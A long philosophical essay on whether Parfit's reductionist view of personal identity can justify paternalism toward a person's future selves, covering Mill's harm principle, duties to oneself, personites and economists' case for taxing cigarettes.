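Birks (2023), in *Identity-relative paternalism and allowing harm to others*, turned to the harm that people allow. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* mentions that Birks had questioned in earlier work, for reasons unrelated to future selves, whether preventing harm to others is so much easier to justify than preventing harm to oneself. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is awkward for a rule that is mainly about refusing treatment, because a woman who refuses a screening test only fails to stop her later self's cancer, whereas a smoker damages his later self's lungs.

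Mill thought that people can harm others by doing nothing, but that compelling them to act calls for much more caution than stopping them from doing harm. Laws mostly reflect the same caution. Many countries make it a crime to leave a stranger in danger when helping would be easy and safe, while English law generally doesn't. Hardly any legal system requires a person to accept a serious burden or risk for a stranger. So if a later self has only a stranger's claims, people may usually refuse treatment that would help her, unless the treatment is very easy to accept.

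This weakens Wilkinson's argument from existing vaccine mandates to mandates that protect distant future selves. An unvaccinated person can infect her neighbour and so become a cause of his illness, but a woman who declines the HPV vaccine and develops cervical cancer at fifty was not infected by her younger self. A parallel case would be a hypothetical injection that does nothing for its recipient but protects one stranger from cancer decades later. Some people would think the state could require this because the injection is such a small burden. Others would see it as a small version of what nobody may do to Cain. Wilkinson's argument depends on the first view, which existing vaccine mandates don't establish.

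He could say instead that a later self has stronger claims than a stranger. Parents must feed their children and take them to a doctor, so they aren't excused because they only allowed a harm. If people have a similar duty to their later selves, refusing screening could count as neglect, as Wilkinson's comparison with elder abuse suggests. But this duty would depend on a close relationship, while the rule otherwise gives more protection as the relationship weakens. The duty is therefore a poor explanation of why the most distant selves need the most protection.

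### What happens to autonomy?

People who defend paternalism in medicine usually deny either that autonomy always outweighs other principles or that a particular decision was autonomous, as Auckland observes in *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023). Both arguments appear in debates about advance directives, where writers have asked whether a patient's past choice should always prevail over her present interests.

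Identity-relative paternalism seems to offer a third route. It accepts that autonomy is important and that the smoker's choice is autonomous, but questions whether his authority extends to a man fifty years older. In practice it often depends on the older claims. The simplest reason to ignore John's directive is that he decided by rolling dice rather than by considered judgement, and the next simplest is that he had probably changed his mind. Neither reason requires a view about personal identity, which supports the critics who said that existing principles give the same answer. The rule adds something only where the choice was informed and deliberate and the harm arrives much later, and such cases are fairly rare in medicine.

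The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser was more sympathetic. In her commentary *Medical choices and changing selves*, she agrees that Parfit's account can contribute to the ethics of patients' choices. Her own work emphasises that the account challenges the usual understanding of advance directives, especially in dementia, and she has urged people who write directives to consider the harm these could do. Her advice is compatible with leaving the decision to the patient. It fits Saunders's and Schantz's criticisms better than a rule of intervention does, because a woman can be uncertain about her own future without anyone having to overrule her.

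Wilkinson suggests that his view explains why doctors often feel deeply conflicted when a patient makes a disastrous choice. He thinks they may recognise the choice as morally wrong, although the patient has a legal right to make it. But doctors would feel the same if they cared about the patient. The feeling would support Wilkinson's explanation only if it were stronger for distant harms than for near ones. Armitage's reaction to his own cases suggests the opposite, since Maggie's imminent blindness troubled him more than Alan's distant cancer.

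A deeper difficulty is that the rule weighs autonomy against harm at all. In the formula used above, James may refuse the vaccine because his claim of 143 exceeds a harm of 100. If the harm were 200, his doctors could force the vaccine on him, even though his later self is hardly distant. But in current medical practice, a competent patient may refuse treatment however much he stands to lose, and Wilkinson wanted to leave that right intact for near harms.

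*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* mentions in passing another explanation of the right, which some philosophers hold, that a person's will *excludes* certain reasons. When James refuses, his doctor may no longer act on the ground that the vaccine would be good for him, however large the benefit. This explains James's case better than any weighing of reasons. But it is hard to see how a will could exclude reasons by degrees, since the young smoker's decision either rules out acting for the old man's good or it doesn't. If it always does, the rule never applies. If it stops doing so below some level of connectedness, say a half, then a woman at 0.51 could refuse anything and a woman at 0.49 could be overruled for a moderate benefit. Wilkinson's reply about vague boundaries doesn't remove this jump. The law does give people full authority over their medical care on a particular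 birthday, although nobody matures overnight. It can do this fairly because anyone can check a date of birth, but there is no comparable record of how connected a person is to the self she will be in thirty years.

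## If personal identity matters less, do the moral boundaries between people matter less too?

Parfit concluded that identity as such gives a person no reason to care about her own future. Whether other people may use force to protect her later self is a separate moral question. Someone could accept Parfit's conclusion and still draw the line between one person and another where Mill did.

The moral boundaries between people depend on what philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. A dentist may hurt a patient now to spare her worse pain later, because she gets the benefit, but he may not hurt her to spare the next patient worse pain. Utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, see no basic difference between the two cases, and the American philosopher John Rawls complained that they do not take the distinction between persons seriously. In 1973 Parfit defended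 them by arguing that if a life consists only in connected experiences and actions, its unity is less deep than we thought, and so is the difference between lives.

He again compared people with nations. Suppose we can help only one of two nations, and we can relieve more suffering in the one whose people suffered less in earlier centuries. Most of us would help that nation rather than accept more suffering overall to make the two histories more equal. A reductionist might come to think the same way about two people.

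### Caring about oneself and respecting others

In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) accepts reductionism and that identity is not what matters in survival, but denies that this makes persons less important in morality. To defend this view, he has to show that a whole life is still one unit and different lives are still separate.

Parfit divided lives into earlier and later selves because psychological connectedness fades. Steuwer replies that Parfit ran together two questions, how much we want to stay connected to our later selves and how much we care about what happens to them. A woman may dread Alzheimer's disease because it will take away her memories and plans, but it doesn't follow that she cares less about what will happen to her once she has it. If she learned that someone would torture her after the disease had set in, she would be as horrified as if she were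 going to be healthy. Similarly, parents badly want their children to be happy and successful, but they don't love them less when they aren't.

Torture is a poor test, though, because an enormous harm is still enormous after it is discounted. A mild headache in forty years would be a better test, and many people might discount that.

Steuwer also imagines a young woman from a working-class family who is deciding whether to go to university and can foresee that it will change her. If connectedness is most of what matters, she should discount the benefits because they will go to someone less connected to her. He finds this an implausible way to think about the choice.

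Parfit has an answer, because he held only that a person *may* discount her future in this way. On his view, the young woman makes no mistake if she counts the graduate's life in full. But she would also make no mistake if she turned down university because the person who benefited would have changed, which is still odd.

If Steuwer is right that continuity mainly matters and doesn't fade in real lives, the whole life remains the moral unit. This would protect the harm principle, but it would also remove Parfit's excuse for the smoker and restore soft paternalists' argument that the smoker is making a mistake.

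The separateness of different lives is easier to defend. Parfit wrote that once he became a reductionist, other people seemed closer to him. But Steuwer points out that some psychological links are "from the inside". Someone who heard Parfit lecture may remember seeing him at the front of the room, but only Parfit could remember giving the lecture. Similarly, one person's intention doesn't lead directly to another person's action. Outside science fiction, nobody shares such links with anyone else. So however much the smoker changes by sixty-eight, he has a kind of link to the eighteen-year-old that no stranger has.

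Parfit also gave an argument that doesn't depend on connectedness. If facts about persons consist only in facts about bodies and experiences, he argued, we have no reason to think they matter more than those other facts do. The philosopher Mark Johnston called this the "argument from below". He objected that it would prove too much, because if everything consists of tiny particles, only the particles could matter, and they clearly have no value by themselves. Steuwer adds the example of the *Mona Lisa*, which consists of pigment on a poplar panel but matters much more than pigment.

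Parfit replied in 1995 with an example that favours him. People disagree about how to define death, but what should matter morally is which functions have stopped, not whether the word "dead" applies. He thought that questions about identity, too, are only about our language once we know all the other facts.

Steuwer answers that persons may be more like statues. A statue consists of clay, but it is a real thing, and someone can destroy it without destroying the clay. The economist and philosopher John Broome challenged this comparison by imagining one person's life cut into two, with a different person living each half. He could not see why the world with one person should contain more or less value than the world with two. But a woman can spend her twenties training for something she achieves in her fifties, and two people who each live half her life can't do that. This is a good reason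 to think that whole lives matter, though it leaves open how much weight they should have against a large gain to somebody else.

### Adams and the innocent replica

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), the philosopher Robert Adams argues that Parfit misunderstood why people care about identity. Adams observes that hardly anyone first concludes that she has a soul and then decides to care about her future. People care about themselves and those they love without such a reason. He quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf, who became a reductionist after reading Parfit and was no less interested in persons afterwards. Wolf also pointed out that small children are only weakly connected to the adults they will become. If weak connections justified weak concern, a loving parent would have little reason to make a child unhappy now for that adult's sake.

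Wolf defended our concern for persons partly by arguing that life goes better with it. Parfit replied that good effects can give us a reason to keep a concern but can't show that it is rational. Even if we were better off not caring about pain on future Tuesdays, he thought, it would be irrational not to care. Adams therefore makes a more modest claim. Marriages, thirty-year mortgages and responsibility for past conduct all depend on treating a life as a whole, and people can make sense of their lives this way. This creates a presumption that they are not irrational to continue. It doesn't show that Parfit's more detached attitude is irrational, but a critic of Mill who wants to justify force by appealing to that attitude must show more than that it is permissible.

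The sharpest disagreement concerns the traveller who stays on Earth while his replica wakes up on Mars. Suppose the traveller had committed a crime before he was copied. Most people would say that the replica is innocent, because he is a different person. But the replica lacks only the normal cause of his memories, a brain that went on existing. Parfit inferred that people who call him innocent must believe that guilt requires a further fact, such as a soul. If there is no such fact, he argued, nobody deserves punishment, and by the same reasoning nobody can be compensated at one time for a burden at another.

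Adams called this "an outrageous argument". People who say that the replica is innocent because he is someone else mean that guilt stays with the person, whatever makes him that person. Similarly, Mill's harm principle depends on the smoker and the old man being the same person, and reductionists agree that they are.

Parfit's comparison of people to nations also supports his view less than he hoped. Almost nobody thinks nations have souls, but most of us think they can be guilty or receive compensation. Adams reports that Parfit conceded to Wolf that the comparison does not help show that personal identity is unimportant.

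Another test case involves a promise. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might see the young man she married as if he were someone else, and so feel bound by a promise to him that her husband could not release her from.

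Adams reverses the politics, so that the young couple are conservatives and the wife promises never to let her husband give the land away. Years later both have become liberals and want to give it away. Adams thinks she would feel no remaining obligation from the promise. But if she had made it to her late father-in-law, she probably would, even if she decided to break it. So an earlier self does not seem to have the standing of another person. However, Adams suggests that she may owe her father-in-law gratitude, which could explain part of the difference.

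### Parfit's later theories

In *On What Matters*, Parfit defended moral theories that seem to need clear boundaries between people. He did not mention his reductionism in that book, though he continued to defend it. In *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, Suikkanen asks how these theories fit with his reductionism.

One of these theories comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is right if it conforms to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle on her own behalf. She may add up the burdens it would impose on her at different times in her life, but may not add other people's burdens to her own. This is a very pure form of the separateness of persons, and applying it requires knowing which burdens belong to whom.

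Suikkanen shows the difficulty with a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body. Call the resulting people Lefty and Righty. Parfit thought there was no true answer to which of them, if either, is the original man. Suppose that under principle P the man bears a burden of 5 in each of two periods before the division, and Lefty and Righty each bear 5 in both of the two periods after it. A woman called Ann bears only 1 in each of the four periods. Principle Q swaps the 5s and the 1s.

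| If the original man | Strongest objection to P | Strongest objection to Q | Principle that stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not survive | 10 | 20 (Ann) | P |
| Is Lefty, or is Righty | 20 | 20 (Ann) | Q, on the next strongest objection |
| Is both | 30 | 20 (Ann) | Q |

The right principle therefore depends on a question that, according to Parfit, has no answer. But Parfit didn't accept Scanlon's restriction on adding burdens together. He imagined that one person, Blue, and several others will all die at 30 unless we help. We can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has more to lose than any other individual, so Scanlon's theory favours Blue. Parfit thought that if there were more than seven others, we should give everyone the five years, because this would be fairer and would add more years in total. To get this result, he let people combine their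 objections.

Suikkanen points out that this change also removes the conflict with reductionism, because the objections could then come from momentary stages of people, regardless of which stages belonged to the same person. In the example, the burdens add up to 34 under P and 26 under Q, whatever happened to the man.

This makes Parfit's views consistent, but it doesn't show that a reductionist must give up Scanlon's restriction. Surgeons don't actually divide people, and in every actual life it is clear enough whose burdens are whose. Suikkanen mentions a compromise in which burdens may be added up only across psychologically related stages. In ordinary life, this would leave the boundaries between people nearly unchanged.

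### Who pays when the smoker stops?

So far the earlier self has mainly been a threat to the later one. But if they are like two people, the earlier self can also be a victim. Suppose officials stop an eighteen-year-old from smoking. He loses pleasures worth 10, and his sixty-eight-year-old self is better off by 30. There are three ways to describe this.

| View | Who loses 10 | Who gains 30 | Does the gain make up for the loss? |
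|---|---|---|---|
| One whole life | The smoker | The smoker | Yes, he is 20 better off |
| Separate selves | The earlier self | The later self | No, someone else receives it |
| Fairness carries less weight | The earlier self | The later self | No, but this matters little |

If we look at one whole life, nobody can call the result unfair. The smoker can still object that the decision was his, and Mill would agree with him.

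If the selves are separate, the boy bears the burden and the old man benefits. Paternalists sometimes say "you'll thank me later", but here the thanks would come from someone else. Parfit noted that a reductionist might say the same about a child who undergoes hardship for the sake of the adult he will become. The harm principle can still justify stopping the boy from smoking, provided that the benefit consists of preventing harm he would have done to the old man's lungs. The boy then has no claim to compensation, just as a factory owner has none when he has to stop poisoning a river.

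Suppose instead that the 30 is a comfortable pension, and the 10 is what the boy must save to pay for it. On this view the officials are making one person work for another's benefit, and the harm principle doesn't permit that. This makes compulsory saving harder to defend than if the boy and the pensioner were the same person, since a saver normally gets his money back.

Fairness between selves has stranger results. A student might have a welfare of 30 now and expect 60 in middle age. If she studies hard, giving up 10 now to gain 30 later, the figures become 20 and 90, and the gap between her selves grows from 30 to 70. Anyone who cares about equality between selves then has a reason to stop her from studying so hard. For a young man with 50 now and only 20 in old age, equality favours the same sacrifice, because the figures become 40 and 50 and the gap shrinks from 30 to 10.

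One could soften this view by letting the gain partly make up for the loss. Adams points out that Parfit cannot consistently deny such compensation, because if the future existence of someone psychologically related to me is about as good for me as survival, then benefits to that person should count as benefits to me. On the earlier invented figures, the smoker's reason to care about his old age is 0.6 of its full strength, so a gain of 30 is worth 18 to him now, more than the 10 he loses. But this comes close to treating his life as a single whole again, so Mill's objection applies again.

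Reductionism might extend principles of fairness to the parts of a single life, but Parfit suggested that it more strongly supports weakening them everywhere. He accepted that a benefit to one person cannot *compensate* another for a burden, but he thought it might still *morally outweigh* the burden, and that reductionism makes this easier to believe. Steuwer sees why weakening these principles might appeal to a reductionist. The borders between selves are vague and the selves overlap, so it seems odd to give those borders great moral importance.

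On this view, the case for stopping the smoker is that 30 is more than 10. But we would then have the same reason to force Cain to give Abel part of his liver, if the operation would leave Cain 10 worse off and Abel 30 better off. Cain refused, but he hasn't harmed Abel, and the harm principle is supposed to protect people in his position. So the smoker's case no longer meets Mill's condition that force must prevent harm to others, and the condition itself has lost its importance.

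A weaker version of the view has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose we may impose a burden on one person only if it brings others a benefit at least five times as large. A gain of 30 then doesn't justify a loss of 10. If reductionism persuades us to lower the requirement from five times to two, the gain does justify the loss, both for the smoker and for Cain. We can't lower the requirement only for people with weak links to their later selves, because Parfit thought that identity is less deep in every case, even where the connections are strongest. Wilkinson's distinction between near and distant selves would lose its purpose, and James, whose later self is close, could no longer rely on it when he refused the vaccine.

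### Beings that do not live to see the benefit

A related puzzle arises even if connectedness never weakens. Many philosophers think that a person extends through time as a road extends through space, with different parts at different times. On this view, there is also something that consists of a man's life up to his fiftieth birthday. Mark Johnston calls such things *personites*, and *Are personites a problem for endurantists?* (2020) describes them as shorter-lived, very person-like things that extend across only part of a person's life. Eric Olson calls them "subpeople".

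A personite seems no different in itself from a possible person with the same lifespan. If moral status depends on what a being is like in itself, the personite has moral status too. In Johnston's example, Mark takes Hungarian classes for their future benefits. One of his personites, "Shorty", sits through the classes but will not exist to enjoy the benefits, so Mark seems to have imposed a burden on Shorty for somebody else's good. According to *Self-Making and Subpeople*, this problem threatens to make any sacrifice for long-term goals impermissible, and to upset ordinary practices of punishment, reward and grief. By this reasoning, a smoker who quit at eighteen would wrong every personite that ended before his lungs would have failed.

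One reply is that personites have no moral status, although the person they belong to does. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* considers this reply and another that seems to me more useful here.

It begins from ordinary judgements. Even if we learned for certain that people have parts at different times, we would still think that Mark may make Shorty learn Hungarian, and that a neighbour may not enrol Mark in classes without his consent. So Mark's authority over Shorty differs from anyone's authority over Mark. Mill's line therefore stays in place even if there are several beings on Mark's side of it, but the argument doesn't explain why Mark has that authority.

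Other philosophers change the theory of persistence. Stage theorists hold that a person is, strictly speaking, a momentary stage, so nothing that lasts for years could be just like a person. Noonan (2022) replies that a reworked version of Johnston's argument threatens stage theorists as much as anyone else. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* defends the view that people have parts at different times. It accepts that a life then contains more than one morally considerable being, but argues that ordinary ethical thinking can survive this. Noonan (2025) presents Johnston's conclusion as a choice between giving up a generous view of what exists and giving up central moral intuitions, and notes that many people disagree with it. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, thinks Johnston's challenge to a morality based on persons is less successful than new arguments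 in Parfit's style, so anyone who solves the personite problem may still have to answer Parfit.

Parfit has a simple way to avoid personites. In 1973 he wrote that when we speak of successive selves, we imply only that psychological connections have weakened, not that we have discovered a new type of thing. But defenders of Wilkinson's rule who accept this face the original problem again, because the smoker harms nobody else. If they instead treat later selves as separate beings with their own claims, they have to explain why Shorty has no such claims.

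## Can future selves be protected without Parfit's view of identity?

Defenders of interference can avoid the puzzle about Shorty by treating the smoker as one person from eighteen to sixty-eight. On that basis, writers have tried three ways to justify protecting him in old age. The philosopher Ben Davies appeals to changes in what a person values, Paul Schofield to duties people owe themselves, and several economists to conflicts among a person's own preferences.

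### A chooser whose values will change

Davies takes his main example from Paul Bou-Habib. A woman believes youth is what makes a life good, and she accepts large losses in old age for small gains now. She saves nothing and ignores any health problem that will not trouble her while she is young. At seventy she is poor and ill. She may still think the bargain was worth it, or she may have gone through an evaluative shift and now think her youthful values were wrong.

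Davies separates this from ordinary regret. Someone who loses a sensible bet may regret losing and still be willing to make the same bet again, but the woman rejects the outlook behind her choice. She may even have foreseen this at twenty, and counted her later regret among the drawbacks she was willing to accept. So Davies doesn't claim that she was ignorant or irrational. He wants a case for hard paternalism that even someone who thinks a person's good depends on her own values could accept.

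This sets Davies apart from Arneson, who imagines a teenager who decides to kill himself after a moderate setback. Arneson weighs the harm against the interference and concludes that others should stop the boy. Davies would stop him too, but he thinks Arneson simply overrules the boy's judgement about his own life. Davies thinks we want to stop the boy because we expect him to value his life again. He contrasts this with a case in Belgium, reported in 2015, in which doctors allowed a severely depressed woman to end her life because they thought she was unlikely to improve.

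Davies considers three objections to paternalism and argues that each loses force when a person's values will change. One is that paternalists are arrogant, because a person knows her own values best. But, like the smoker at eighteen, she knows only her present values from the inside. Other people may predict better than she can what she will care about at seventy, because they have seen many people give up an outlook like hers. If she agrees that she will change but insists that her older self will be mistaken, she is dismissing a sincere judgement that she has never seen from the inside, which is what she accuses the paternalist of doing.

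Another objection is that interference makes a life go worse. People dislike it, and running one's own life may be part of living well. Davies accepts that forcing the woman to save makes her life worse in both ways. But if nobody intervenes, she runs her life only while she is young, because at seventy she has new aims and no means of pursuing them.

The last objection is that paternalism is disrespectful because it treats a competent adult as though her judgement were defective. Davies replies that an official who makes her save need not think her judgement is defective. He intervenes because she will make two conflicting judgements about the same life, and he would leave her alone if she were going to keep her youthful values to the end. Similarly, we don't accuse people of incompetence when we stop them from harming others.

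Feinberg would resist this comparison because, in his view, a young woman has authority over her old age, whereas a driver has none over the pedestrian he is about to hit. Davies replies that it is arbitrary to assume that any loss of control must fall on her later years. He is right that an earlier outlook isn't better just because it came first. But Davies treats control as a good to divide between youth and old age, while Feinberg treats it as a right, which need not be shared equally between the two periods.

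An anonymous reviewer asked Davies about someone who once wanted an intervention but opposes it when the time comes. Nobody would force it on her because of her earlier wish, so the reviewer asked why a person's later wishes should count now. Davies answers that in the reviewer's case all the costs and benefits come after she has changed her mind, whereas the youth-oriented woman's choices affect her both before and after the change.

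Even if her later wishes count, others could wait and help her when she is old, for example with a taxpayer-funded pension, which would not be paternalistic. Davies agrees that rescue may be preferable when other things are equal, but it often costs other people much more than prevention, and he thinks they may choose the cheaper course. This argument appeals to other people's interests, as the Rhode Island court did when it upheld a helmet law to save public money. The case for compulsion also depends on whether later help can repair the harm, since money can relieve poverty at seventy but can't restore a smoker's lungs.

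The argument so far assumes that a person's values will change, but this is almost never certain. Davies extends it to cases of risk by comparing them with harm to others, where we stop a reckless driver even if he would have hit nobody. Someone might object that respect is different from harm, since nobody has to respect opinions that no one will ever hold. Davies replies that we owe the respect to the woman in front of us, and that we fail her if we count her future preferences only when they match her present ones.

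He sets no exact threshold but suggests that a less likely change may have to threaten a worse harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that compulsory saving imposes a burden of 10 on a young woman, and that the pension will be worth 30 to her if her values change and 5 if they don't. Banning a tattoo would also impose a burden of 10. It would spare her 8 in later regret if she changed her mind, but deprive her of 6 in later enjoyment if she didn't.

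| Chance that her values change | Later gain from compulsory saving | Later gain from a tattoo ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 8 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 7.5 | −4.6 |

The benefits of compulsory saving outweigh its burdens whenever the chance of change is above 20 per cent, but the benefits of the ban never do. Davies also rejects a tattoo ban, partly because many people go on liking their tattoos and partly because someone who comes to hate hers can usually still live by her new values. He suggests that a minimal case for interference would be a considerable risk that a person will both fall below a decent standard of living and reject the outlook that led her there.

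This extension fits the teenager badly. If nobody stops him, he dies and never comes to hold the view from which he would have valued his life. Davies says we have no reason to respect a view that nobody will hold, so the boy's later view can count only because stopping him would bring it about.

At most, then, Davies's argument justifies measures such as compulsory pensions, and perhaps limits on smoking, for people who will probably reject their present priorities. Unlike Parfit's argument, it could cover someone who gives away her house a month before a religious conversion, although she will keep nearly all her memories. Parfit's argument would cover a smoker who still thinks at sixty-eight that the pleasure was worth it, but Davies's doesn't. Psychologists also know less about how values change than about personality. Among Wilkinson's patients, John fits Davies's argument best, because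 he gave up rolling dice long ago. If James falls ill, he may learn that the vaccine contained no microchip, but this would correct a belief without changing his values.

### Can a person release herself from a duty to herself?

Davies says his argument doesn't depend on the young woman owing her older self anything. In *Duty to Self* (2021), the philosopher Paul Schofield argues that she does owe herself something, because she occupies different standpoints over time, though she remains one person. By a standpoint he means a point of view from which she feels, judges and wants things.

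A duty *to* oneself is more than a duty *about* oneself. A surgeon should sleep before an operation, but she owes this to her patients. If she owed it to herself, she would wrong herself by staying up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains why many philosophers have found duties to oneself paradoxical. If I owe you five dollars, you can release me from the debt. If I owe myself five dollars, I can release myself whenever I like, and a duty that I can drop at will hardly seems to bind me. Marcus Singer concluded in 1959 that nobody has duties to herself. Thomas Hobbes had argued similarly that a sovereign is not bound by the law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him.

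Followers of Kant usually reply that people can't release themselves from duties to themselves. These duties resemble the duty to love one's neighbours, who cannot choose to stop mattering. But Kant thought that others can compel people to perform only duties of a different kind, such as paying debts. This reply may rescue duties to oneself, but it gives the state no reason to enforce them, so Schofield needs duties that are more like debts.

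Schofield's solution is that the release must come from the standpoint of the person affected, at the time she is affected. A smoker of eighteen doesn't yet occupy the standpoint of a man of sixty-eight who can hardly breathe. He may be sure that he will forgive himself, but Schofield points out that I may not walk into someone's house just because I know she would have let me in. She has to actually agree, and the smoker can't do that as an old man until after he has smoked the cigarettes.

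Many liberals think that a government shouldn't punish foolishness or vice but may enforce the duties that protect people's freedom. Schofield includes duties to oneself among the duties it may enforce. Muñoz (2023), in his *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield*, describes some of what this would allow. The state may stop a smoker from doing irreparable damage to his future body. It may limit how much he borrows, so that he doesn't have to work in later life to pay for long-past pleasures. And it may outlaw contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. Muñoz accepts that a law could allow protein shakes and forbid tobacco, but he wonders about the cases in between, such as junk food, face tattoos and unflossed teeth.

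Perhaps the state can't enforce a duty until someone demands it. Courts usually collect a debt because the creditor asks them to, but a future self fifty years away can't ask yet. Schofield answers with the example of a burglar who slips past a homeowner. She never tells him to leave, but he still wrongs her, because she could have told him to.

The rule about release causes more trouble. Muñoz asks whether a patient can consent now to an operation this afternoon. If only her standpoint this afternoon counts, it seems she can't. She may change her mind before the surgeon begins, but that shows only that later refusals override earlier consent. On Schofield's view the earlier consent never counted, which would also threaten yearlong contracts and promises to be faithful.

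Sacrifices for one's own benefit raise a similar problem. Someone may reasonably choose a painful operation next month to avoid years of worse pain, but we would not normally let a surgeon impose such an operation on one person to spare others. Schofield leaves open how much people owe their later selves. Schaab replies in *Binding Oneself* that Schofield has to say they owe their later selves much less than they owe other people, and has to explain why. The obvious explanation, that the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit, treats the life as a whole, so Mill's objection applies again.

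It is also odd to say that a standpoint can be wronged. Muñoz discusses an objection by the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina, who applies the non-identity problem to standpoints. If the young man gives up cigarettes, the old man's painful standpoint doesn't improve, because a healthy one takes its place. We could reply, as Wilkinson did about Jenny, that the *person* would have been better off, but Muñoz doubts that this fits Schofield's account of standpoints. The *Dialectica* book review of *Duty to Self* adds that some people may have no conflicting standpoints. A monk who is content with a life of devotion may have only one standpoint, and so, it seems, no duties to himself.

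Muñoz's own view makes release much easier. He believes that people have the same basic rights against themselves as against others, and that they waive their rights against themselves simply by choosing to do what those rights forbid. He calls such rights "finkish", a philosophers' term for a property that disappears just when something would bring it out, like the fragility of a glass that turns to stone whenever a hammer comes near. On this view the smoker releases himself by lighting up, and the state has nothing to enforce. Muñoz still thinks these rights help protect people from others' demands. If Amanda could save Bert by crushing her own arm, and someone blamed her for refusing, she could answer that it's her body and she isn't willing to harm it. A paternalist, by contrast, would use her right against herself to justify interfering with her choices.

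Schaab objects that this defence is circular, because Amanda has the right only as long as she refuses to harm herself, and the refusal is what she is trying to justify. Schaab also gives an example in which self-blame seems to make sense. Francis destroys his best painting because his contemptuous older brother laughed at it, and afterwards blames himself. If he released himself from his duty by destroying the painting, it is hard to see what he can blame himself for.

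Schofield compares a person with a duty she can waive to a prisoner who holds the key to his own handcuffs. Schaab thinks that releasing oneself may be hard. Kanygina, for example, holds that people can release themselves only by a choice that they endorse on reflection. On her view, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado doesn't release himself, but a leading scientist does if she injects herself after careful thought because she believes the research is worth the risk. Schaab's own account depends on people's roles. Someone who is both a philosopher and a keen gamer may owe it to himself, as a philosopher, to finish a paper. He can't escape this duty just because he wants to play a video game, since that desire doesn't belong to him as a philosopher.

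Schaab also argues that such duties do not depend on separation in time. Suppose Schofield is right that a man can owe it to his later self to finish the paper, and suppose the later self could release him by time travel or telepathy. The duty would still bind him until he was released, just as a promise to a friend binds even if the friend could cancel it over the phone. The philosopher and the gamer are in much the same position, except that the man occupies both standpoints at once. Schaab concludes that if duties to a later self bind, so do duties between these two standpoints.

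If so, duties to oneself can bind without any appeal to distant selves, but they justify much less interference. By Kanygina's test, an eighteen-year-old who lights a cigarette to impress his friends hasn't released himself from his duty to himself, while a second young man who has thought about lung disease and decided that he prefers to smoke has done so. A government could use this view to defend a waiting period or a compulsory talk with a doctor, but afterwards it would have to let the second man smoke. A soft paternalist would recommend much the same policy.

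### Self-command and the price of cigarettes

The economist Schelling (1982) opens *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and a blacksmith comes to seal the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen and begs the men not to do it, but three sailors hold him down. Later he shows no sign of resenting it.

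Schelling was interested in choices that people would make differently if they could settle them in advance. Most changes of preference don't create this problem. A traveller who expects to want the late film asks for a hotel room with a television. Another asks for a room without one because she expects to want the film. Schelling says that people like her act *as if* two selves took turns in command, but he leaves open whether there really are two. Her preferences alternate, perhaps every evening, whereas Davies's youth-oriented woman changes her values once, over decades.

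We usually side with the person who planned to get up over the one who won't get out of bed. Schelling grew less sure that this is fair. He noticed that he wrote about the problem only when he was awake. He also asked what Ahab's later gratitude would prove, since Ahab might take back his thanks to the sailors if he learned that his other leg needed the iron too. Schelling doubted that anyone could weigh an hour of agony against the years of life gained. He admitted that he was taking sides when he backed the Ahab who wants to live.

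This makes Schelling cautious about what the law should do. In America at the time, a woman could not authorise the managers of a weight-loss camp to hold her there after she asked to leave. Schelling imagined a register that drinkers could choose to join, which would make it an offence to serve them alcohol. Dresser had already analysed a similar proposal, under which patients would authorise a psychiatrist to have them committed during a future episode of illness. Schelling worried that the wrong self might sign up first, that employers and judges might pressure people into "voluntary" promises, and that a man who had forsworn cigarettes might learn that he was dying and had little reason left to abstain. He still thought that cautious experiments were worth trying. But a register protects only people who choose to join it, so it does nothing for a smoker who has no wish to stop.

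Economists used to defend cigarette taxes by pointing to the costs that smokers impose on other people. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "rational addiction" model, smokers foresee the harm to themselves and weigh it consistently, so a government has no reason to tax them for it. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi studied state tax rises that had been enacted but had not yet taken effect, and found that smokers do look ahead. But they also pointed to strong evidence that people underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for ways to control themselves.

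They therefore changed one assumption, so that a smoker in their model discounts more steeply between now and the next period than between any two later periods. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* claims only that the evidence fits this assumption at least as well as the older one.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a pack of cigarettes gives a smoker pleasure worth $8 more than its price and later does her $10 of harm. She counts today's benefits and harms at full value and all later ones at 70 per cent.

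| When she considers the pack | Pleasure | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | $5.60 | $7.00 | −$1.40, so she plans not to smoke |
| On the day | $8.00 | $7.00 | +$1.00, so she smokes |
| On the day, with a $3 tax | $5.00 | $7.00 | −$2.00, so she doesn't smoke |

On the day, she ignores 30 per cent of the harm, and the $3 tax makes up for that part. Economists call the part she ignores an *internality*, by analogy with the externalities that people impose on others. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) estimates that the best tax is at least one dollar a pack higher than the rational-addiction model implies. In the simplified version, a smoker who ignored a tenth of a $10 harm or a third of a $3 harm would justify a one-dollar tax. The right figure depends on how strongly people favour the present and on what their lost health is worth, and both are hard to measure. Gruber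 wrote in *Smoking's 'Internalities'* that the traditional model might support a tax below its 1995 level, while smokers' future preferences support a higher one.

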